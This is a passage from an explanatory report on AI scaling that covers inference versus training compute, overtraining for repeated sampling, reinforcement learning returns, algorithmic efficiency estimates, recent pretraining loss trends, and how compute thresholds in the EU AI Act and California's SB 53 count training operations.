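The same count shows when training less reduces total computation. Suppose Jones's exchange rate held for this model, so that a version with a tenth of the training compute could match one ordinary 1,000-token answer by using 15 times the inference compute. The developer would save 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations in training and use an extra 2.8 × 10¹⁵ for each answer, so total computation would stay lower until the model had given about 1.9 billion answers. A billion users would request that many in under five hours, but a research group of 1,000 people would never do so.

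Agent runs use up the saving faster. By the same count, one attempt with 50 million tokens takes 10¹⁹ operations, so 600,000 attempts take as much computation as the training run. This figure is rough because many of an agent's tokens are earlier text that it rereads, and a server can often store and reuse the results of processing that text.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that developers pay for inference at every use and can't spread the cost over many users as they can with training. But it argues that this burden may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of running one collection of tests at a given score falls about 73-fold a year, though the estimate varies greatly between score levels. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold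 in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Snell and colleagues suggest training a model on answers it produced with extra inference compute, so that it later gives better answers without that extra compute. Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious problem for limits on training compute than inference by users is, but found only indirect evidence that developers do it repeatedly.

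### Choosing a model size for its lifetime of use

A developer who knows how much people will use a model can take this into account before training it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, look for the model that reaches a given pretraining loss with the least total computation:

6ND + 2ND_inf

Here D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. They find that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text can match the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and use 17 percent less total computation when D_inf is 2 trillion. To match a 30-billion-parameter model when D_inf is 10 trillion, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 percent.

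When only training counts, the best exchange rate between parameters and text is one. Because a smaller model also saves computation at every use, the best rate becomes

1 + D_inf/(3D)

If a model will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, its developer should keep shrinking it until a 1 percent cut in parameters requires 2 percent more text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, this gives the following choices for a model of Chinchilla's quality:

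| Best size | Training tokens | Lifetime tokens in use | Saving compared with 73 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | none | – |
| 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 8 trillion | 25 percent |
| 24 billion | 8.4 trillion | 47 trillion | 53 percent |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 260 trillion | 69 percent |

The last row lies well outside the range of the Chinchilla runs. To test such extremes, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and up to 1,000 in the larger models trained that far. They took this as evidence against a minimum workable model size. But the corrected Chinchilla formula, which has such a minimum, also predicts that the smallest model's loss would still have about 0.07 left to fall at 10,000 tokens per parameter, so the experiment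 can't settle the question. It did show that formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra text, so the savings above may be too high.

### Training a small model to be sampled many times

Sardana and colleagues assume one answer per question and hold its quality constant. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, let the model answer k times, which costs more but also raises the chance of a right answer. They set one limit for training and another for use:

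6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

C_inf is the total computation allowed per answer token across all k samples. Halving the number of parameters lets a developer double both the amount of training text and the number of samples.

Their first law adds a term for samples to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L now measures error on a task. For each question, it is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of the k answers is right. Within the two limits, L is lowest when

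αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

Without the last term, this is the usual condition for a compute-optimal model. Because of that term, the developer should accept more loss from limited size and train a smaller model on more text.

The second law predicts the share of questions solved. It uses the pretraining formula to estimate the average success rate and how much success rates vary between questions. Using the average alone would overestimate the share solved. If a model solves half the questions 20 percent of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 10 percent, and ten attempts would solve 45 percent of the questions. If the success rate were 10 percent on every question, ten attempts would solve 65 percent.

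Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 85 existing models, then trained 21 heavily overtrained ones to test the predictions. The first law's average error was 2.8 percent and the second's was 8.4 percent, and both laws were somewhat too optimistic. They then compared the best overtrained model with the best model under the usual rule, limiting each to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 × 10⁹ per answer token. Within those limits, a 37-million-parameter model can train on about 115 billion tokens and answer 27 times, while a 901-million-parameter model can train on about 5 billion and answer once.

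The overtrained models won on all eight tasks. Four of the results, in percent of questions solved, were:

| Task | Overtrained model | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reasoning | 57.9 (37 million parameters) | 18.4 (901 million) |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9 (37 million) | 27.3 (455 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6 (84 million) | 5.8 (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14 (149 million) | 0.07 (611 million) |

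The overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the three tasks tested. After fine-tuning on answers alone, the overtrained model solved 66.8 percent of SciQ, a set of science questions, and the usual choice solved 57.6 percent. The best models after fine-tuning were slightly less overtrained than the best models before it, which fits Springer and colleagues' finding that long pretraining makes models harder to fine-tune.

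Roberts and colleagues also extended both laws to 10²⁵ training operations, with inference compute limited to one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. Under both laws, the best models are much smaller than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give. But the largest training budget in the experiments was about 400,000 times smaller than 10²⁵ operations, and no model had more than a billion parameters.

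Their results also assume a perfect check of every answer, which is realistic for code with good tests but not for most of their eight tasks, where a user who could recognise the right answer would rarely need to ask. With only a vote or a weak scorer to choose among samples, the term for k would level off sooner and the best model would be larger. Because training and use have separate limits, the results don't show how to divide a single budget between them, which still depends on how many questions people will ask.

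## What reinforcement learning and better algorithms replace

Reinforcement learning can make a pretrained model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Developers also keep improving algorithms and training text, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. How much pretraining compute reinforcement learning or these improvements can replace depends on how good the pretrained model is and how large the training run is.

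### Learning from rewards

In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a checker gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

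Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how the results of reinforcement learning grow with computation in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their models made 16 attempts at each problem. If 4 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as 0.75 better than average and each wrong one as 0.25 worse. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

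A model therefore has to succeed sometimes before this training can improve it. If it solves a problem 10 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 81 percent chance of including at least one success. That chance falls to 15 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, and to 1.6 percent at 0.1 percent. The initial success rate depends heavily on pretraining. Rewards for partial progress might help with harder problems, but Khatri and colleagues left such rewards to future work.

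Reinforcement learning also gives the model less feedback per operation than pretraining does. Generating a token and then training on it takes about a third more operations than pretraining on the same token, but the only feedback is whether the whole attempt was right. In most of these experiments, an attempt could be up to 14,336 tokens long, and pretraining would give feedback on every token.

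### Returns that level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems that they had left out of training, and found that the share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share before reinforcement learning, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their best method, B was about 2, which gives:

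| Computation relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 percent |
| 1/2 | 20 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 80 percent |
| 4 | 94 percent |
| 10 | 99 percent |

Ten times as much computation can therefore provide half of the possible gain or almost none of it, depending on where the model is on the curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

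The ceiling depends on the training method. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the errors over attempts, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that did better at first ended up worse, so choosing a method from a short test can be a mistake.

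These effects also depend on one another. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, returning the last layer to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still made a larger model perform worse.

Each ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems. New problems or a better starting model could raise the ceiling, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general is near a limit.

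### Why the starting model matters

The larger model in the study, a version of Llama 4 with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts, had a much higher performance ceiling. It passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include these results, calls model scale the most important of the four ways the study tried to use more compute.

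In this comparison, a better starting model replaced five sixths of the reinforcement learning. If the fitted ceilings are right, no amount of reinforcement learning on the same problems would let the smaller model match the larger one. But the two models differed in design as well as size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues left it to future work to find a scaling law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

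Pachocki of OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. He argues that the many methods used to build modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

At first, substituting reinforcement learning also took unusually little extra compute because developers had used so little of it. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Starting from that share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about a third, and another tenfold increase multiplies the new total by nearly three and a half. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Developers can make only a few such increases before reinforcement learning dominates the total.

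### Equal loss, different capability

Kaplan's comparison of loss and capability covers o1 and three Claude models as well as GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
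| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the index, Anthropic added many of its own tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Lower loss helped the OpenAI models, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, but the changes after pretraining helped more. The effect was similar but smaller for the three Claude models, whose scores rose 10 points at almost constant loss.

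Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the gains from o1 and o3, because they also use more inference compute to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer reasoning within the same few months, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Its index has risen by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

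The timing of the acceleration doesn't settle its cause either. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A statistical test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) dated it to the same month and found that progress became 1.95 times as fast. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the test still detected one 38 percent of the time.

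Progress also didn't accelerate on every kind of task. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a model gets only five chances to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This may be because developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. If so, reinforcement learning replaces pretraining best on tasks that resemble its training problems.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

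Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance. If training a model that once took 6 × 10²⁴ operations now takes 10²⁴, efficiency has risen sixfold. The term is somewhat misleading because estimates usually count better training data as well as better algorithms.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from 1,324 benchmark scores for 179 models. They first gave each model a capability C_m and each benchmark a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, so that the predicted score was

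σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A computer found the values that best matched the real scores. This put models that had taken different tests on one scale, without using their release dates or training compute.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C_m = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation had similar training methods but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculated b for the leading models, which rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of Δb reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(Δb/k), so the yearly reduction was a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),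 or about 6.

The sixfold figure is uncertain mainly because the value of k is uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply that efficiency rises fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Across all three, the confidence intervals run from no improvement to 50-fold. For the models with the best methods, rather than the highest capability, efficiency rose about ninefold a year.

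The same slope can be used to convert gains made after pretraining into a rough equivalent in training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scored 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09, o1 2.28 and o3 2.51. With a slope k of 0.168, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is equivalent to 21 times the training compute, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to about 80 times. With the slopes for individual Llama generations, the second figure ranges from 40 to nearly 500 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times the pretraining compute.

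Part of the gain attributed to training in these figures comes from longer reasoning at the time of use. The figures also depend on the assumption that more pretraining would have kept raising capability at the same rate, so they show that the substitution was large but don't establish its exact size.

### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares published estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for pretraining. Including their margins of error, the estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One method picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fits a line to them. This often leaves only a handful of models, and some of the lines imply improvements of 30,000-fold a year.

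Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. An earlier study by Ho and others assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, so the study's estimate of progress over time could include gains that came from differences between developers. The true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

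Some efficiency gains also depend on computation that isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, but couldn't have been made without the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, but couldn't rule out that some developers had used text written by other models.

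Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency, including gains from training after pretraining, rises about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. A simpler comparison suggests 2-fold to 5-fold a year, at the lower end of that range, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same amount of training compute.

### Gains that grow with compute

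Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by undoing past improvements in small transformers and measuring how much more compute each model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The separate savings, including the one from switching to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

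Most of the difference may come from improvements that matter more in larger runs. As an invented example, suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.06 under an old method and C^−0.08 under a new one, where C is the number of operations used in training. To match an old run that used C operations, the new method needs a number proportional to C^(0.06/0.08), or C^0.75. The factor by which it reduces the operations needed therefore grows as C^0.25, so it is 10 times larger for a run 10,000 times larger.

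Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated both curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large run in 2023, and broke down the total saving:

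| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From the 2020 split of parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving might be only about 20-fold. By this estimate, better algorithms have saved developers with little compute far less than the headline figures.

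The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a mixture-of-experts model needs about half the compute of a dense transformer at any scale, so training ever larger mixture-of-experts models brings no further efficiency gain relative to dense transformers. Relative to LSTMs, however, the same models appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year, only because they are larger.

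The extrapolation is a long one. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred thousand times less than the 2023 run. A small error in either slope becomes a large error over that distance. The experiments also left out better data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the recent progress. The published rates compare as follows:

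| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training | 10-fold | 12 months |

Better algorithms can clearly replace training compute over a year or two, but the evidence doesn't establish how quickly. If the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, a developer needs a large training run to benefit fully.

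### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Pachocki's November 2026 post, which proposes pretraining loss as a shared safety measure, gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had started to produce major results in mathematics.

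Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from post-training and reasoning models. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series of losses as evidence that pretraining still brings gains.

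METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measured the change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining losses plotted against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the newer rate. The series has only 13 models, so the exact ratio and the date of the break are uncertain.

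A faster fall in loss could come from more training compute, better algorithms or better text, and the losses alone aren't enough to tell which. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute if methods stayed the same. It would take more if the loss on this code has a minimum that no model can go below, because the 2020 law assumes there isn't one.

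The measurements could also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of splitting text into tokens. OpenAI introduced that method well before 2026, so it could distort the long flat period but wouldn't explain the recent drop. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that the set of test code is small.

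The test consists entirely of code, so a developer could lower this loss by training on more or better code, without improving predictions of other text as much. The recent fall may therefore overstate general progress in pretraining.

Anthropic's figures give some independent support. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an internal model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than earlier Claude models and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) notes that the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, but their heights are not. However, oaoage reports that Anthropic also tests on its own code, so a shift towards code in the training text could have affected both the loss and the capability score.

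Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate, or roughly three or four years at the earlier one. The forecast therefore depends more on whether the acceleration lasts than on the exact loss at which those capabilities appear.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations

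In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many had used far fewer and that outsiders usually overestimated the amount, according to 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning.

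The disclosure covers most but not all models, and gives an upper limit rather than a figure for each. A total for one model's training also leaves out the experiments and failed runs that led to it. Public accounts don't make clear whether the total includes the computation used to write synthetic text or train a teacher model, or how Anthropic counts a model that continues from an earlier model's pretraining.

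Alongside the disclosure, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If Anthropic's runs have grown little, most of that progress must have come from better data, new algorithms or reinforcement learning rather than larger scale. But the disclosure doesn't include how much the runs have grown, so improvements that depend on scale could still have contributed.

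Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, revised his estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in reply to backslashN. He had guessed that they had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which comes to 3 × 10²⁶ operations by the formula 6ND. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 7 × 10²⁵ operations. He also thinks Anthropic probably trained the models in 16 bits rather than 8. The new estimate has about a quarter as many operations but implies about half as many chips, because each 16-bit operation takes longer.

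Nesov thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 may have too. He also suspects that Anthropic continues pretraining some models after their first release. Fable 5.2, for example, could be Fable 5.0 trained on more text. If so, a new version's capability may depend on computation done months earlier as well as on the latest round of training.

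According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because developers may need much less compute than the drafters assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the methods developed in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, so a developer with better methods may train a stronger model instead of using less compute.

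## Counting an input: parameters, chips or training operations

Governments that regulate advanced AI have to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. Most have set a threshold for the number of operations used in training. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that training compute tracks a model's capability and therefore its risks, that reducing it makes the model worse, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can check it. They conclude only that it makes a good first filter. A model above the threshold should get closer study, and the results should decide what else its developer has to do.

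### Inputs with close substitutes

The other inputs a rule could count are easier to replace. A model with half the parameters can match a compute-optimal one if it is trained on about 2.5 times as much text, which takes only a quarter more compute. Counting stored parameters is also misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which can store ten times as many parameters as a dense model trained with the same number of operations. Heim and Koessler add that developers can remove parameters from a trained model without necessarily making it less capable.

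Training text has substitutes too. A larger model needs less text to reach the same performance. Repeating text works almost as well as adding new text for the first few passes, but a count of unique text would miss the repetition. Text quality also matters, and there is no standard way to measure it.

Training time can replace chips almost one for one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster a tenth the size would take 290 days, about a month more than Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible training run.

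A count of total operations covers all these exchanges. Reaching the same performance takes more operations if the split between parameters and text isn't compute-optimal or if text is repeated, and about the same number if the run is spread over more days. Lower precision doesn't reduce the count, because a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one and usually improves the model slightly less.

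| Quantity counted | Correlation with risk | Difficulty of circumvention | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Low to medium | Medium | More text |
| Training text | Medium | Medium to high | A larger model, repeated text |
| Chips in a cluster | Not rated | Not rated | More days |
| Training operations | Medium | High | Better methods, a teacher model, inference compute |

The ratings are Heim and Koessler's, who call them a first pass.

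### How well operations track capability

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

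The first step is well supported when the training method stays the same, but compute is a much worse guide when methods differ. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, made this objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She notes, for example, that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion. This example is stronger evidence against parameter limits than against compute limits. Llama 3 had about 1/22 as many parameters as Falcon, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula 6ND it took about a fifth of the operations. A fivefold difference is still large for a rule that sets a single fixed compute threshold.

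Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship between compute and capability should change gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold. They also think Hooker misdescribes how existing rules use thresholds, since crossing one mostly leads to reporting and testing.

Reinforcement learning has since changed the relationship faster than they expected. According to a joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. OpenAI's o1 then used extra compute, probably less than a tenth of what GPT-4o's pretraining took, to raise the score on a PhD-level science test from 48 to 77 percent, and on the hardest problems in a mathematics test from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

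Adding pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together hides a large difference in what they achieve. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and a tenth as many on reinforcement learning. The total is 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below a threshold of 10²⁶. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to about 21 times the training compute. With a similar gain, this model might perform like one pretrained with nearly 2 × 10²⁷ operations. The comparison is rough, and some of o1's improvement came from reasoning for longer when it is used.

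Heim and Koessler estimated that gains after pretraining were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the compute, but thought they were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of pretraining. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much, and never more than about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of. That advice is now out of date. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

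### What can replace training operations

Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to replace applies to a fixed training method, where using fewer operations produces a worse model. They accept that better methods reduce the compute needed, but regard this as natural progress, not circumvention.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that the distinction doesn't matter much. Compute is a cost, so developers try to reduce it even without a rule, and a threshold gives them another reason to. Bank size, which US financial law uses to decide how strictly to regulate a bank, is different because banks generally want to grow.

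Hyperdimensional is right that the motive is irrelevant for a fixed threshold. At the rates of efficiency gain in the previous section, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in one to three years, so the threshold becomes less accurate even if every developer reports honestly.

Some of the apparent savings come from computation that the rule doesn't count. Epoch AI gives several examples:

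- Rules typically count the training of a distilled model but not that of its teacher. Meta trained its small and medium Llama 4 models with help from a larger one.
- Other models write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which is unusually high.
- Reward models score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers have to train and run them, and the quality of their scores affects what the main model learns.
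- Models can also filter training text, or write the tasks and marking schemes for later training, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K2.

A broader definition of training compute would count these operations, but some would be worth more than others. Epoch AI thinks that periodically adjusting the threshold could account for better pretraining methods, but doubts that this would be enough when developers also change which kinds of training they use.

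Inference compute is harder to include, because most of it comes after release and depends on the user. A model below the threshold could match one above it for a small number of users who use a lot of compute on each answer. Tools can also make a model more useful without further training. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without.

### Early measurement and outside checks

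Compute has a clear advantage over loss and capability scores, which nobody can measure before training. Developers plan large runs carefully, so they can calculate 6ND in advance. Regulators can then require precautions during the run itself, such as protection against theft of the model.

An early estimate is less useful when training continues after release, as Nesov suspects it does for some Claude models. A model could then start below the threshold and cross it later through a series of small updates.

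Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring total training compute, but argue that the details hardly matter when the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year. Their argument is reasonable only for models far from a compute threshold. Estimates for reinforcement learning vary even more. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used one fifth as much compute as its pretraining, more than five times Khatri and colleagues' figure.

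For outside checks, Heim and Koessler rely mainly on the companies that rent out computing power, which can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. Converting chip-hours into operations also requires knowing how fast the chips ran, which depends partly on numeric precision. If 25,000 chips run for 100 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If they work in 8 bits and run twice as fast, they perform 1.7 × 10²⁶, so the same record of chips and days could put the run on either side of 10²⁶. The provider would also need to separate training from experiments and customer use. Some developers, such as Google, own their data centres, so there is no independent provider to ask.

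People without access to company records estimate compute even less accurately, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. Therefore, mainly people with legal access to those records can verify it.

Completely hiding a large run would still be difficult. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds, argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie about it to the government when it has a good chance of getting caught.

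### Counting rules in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that a model above that threshold doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its parameters, training data and number of users.

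The Act's introductory text includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers can estimate the total from their hardware use or from the model's design, with a margin of error of up to 30 percent. Later training by the same developer belongs to the same model. A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

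California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The most demanding duties apply only to developers with high revenue.

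| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations named | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Adjustment for precision | None | None |
| Synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Use after release | Not counted | Not counted |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The state legislature |

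The first difference in wording could matter if developers start to train in integer formats, which the EU definition doesn't literally cover. Heim and Koessler recommend the neutral word "operations" for this reason.

Whether a model is covered could depend on how synthetic data is counted. A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate training text. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if generating the text counts and 9 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't. California's threshold lies between these totals, and its definition doesn't make clear which one applies. The definition also doesn't specify whether the count for reinforcement learning includes generating the model's attempts. Generating them takes about a quarter of the operations in that stage if each token is generated once and trained on once.

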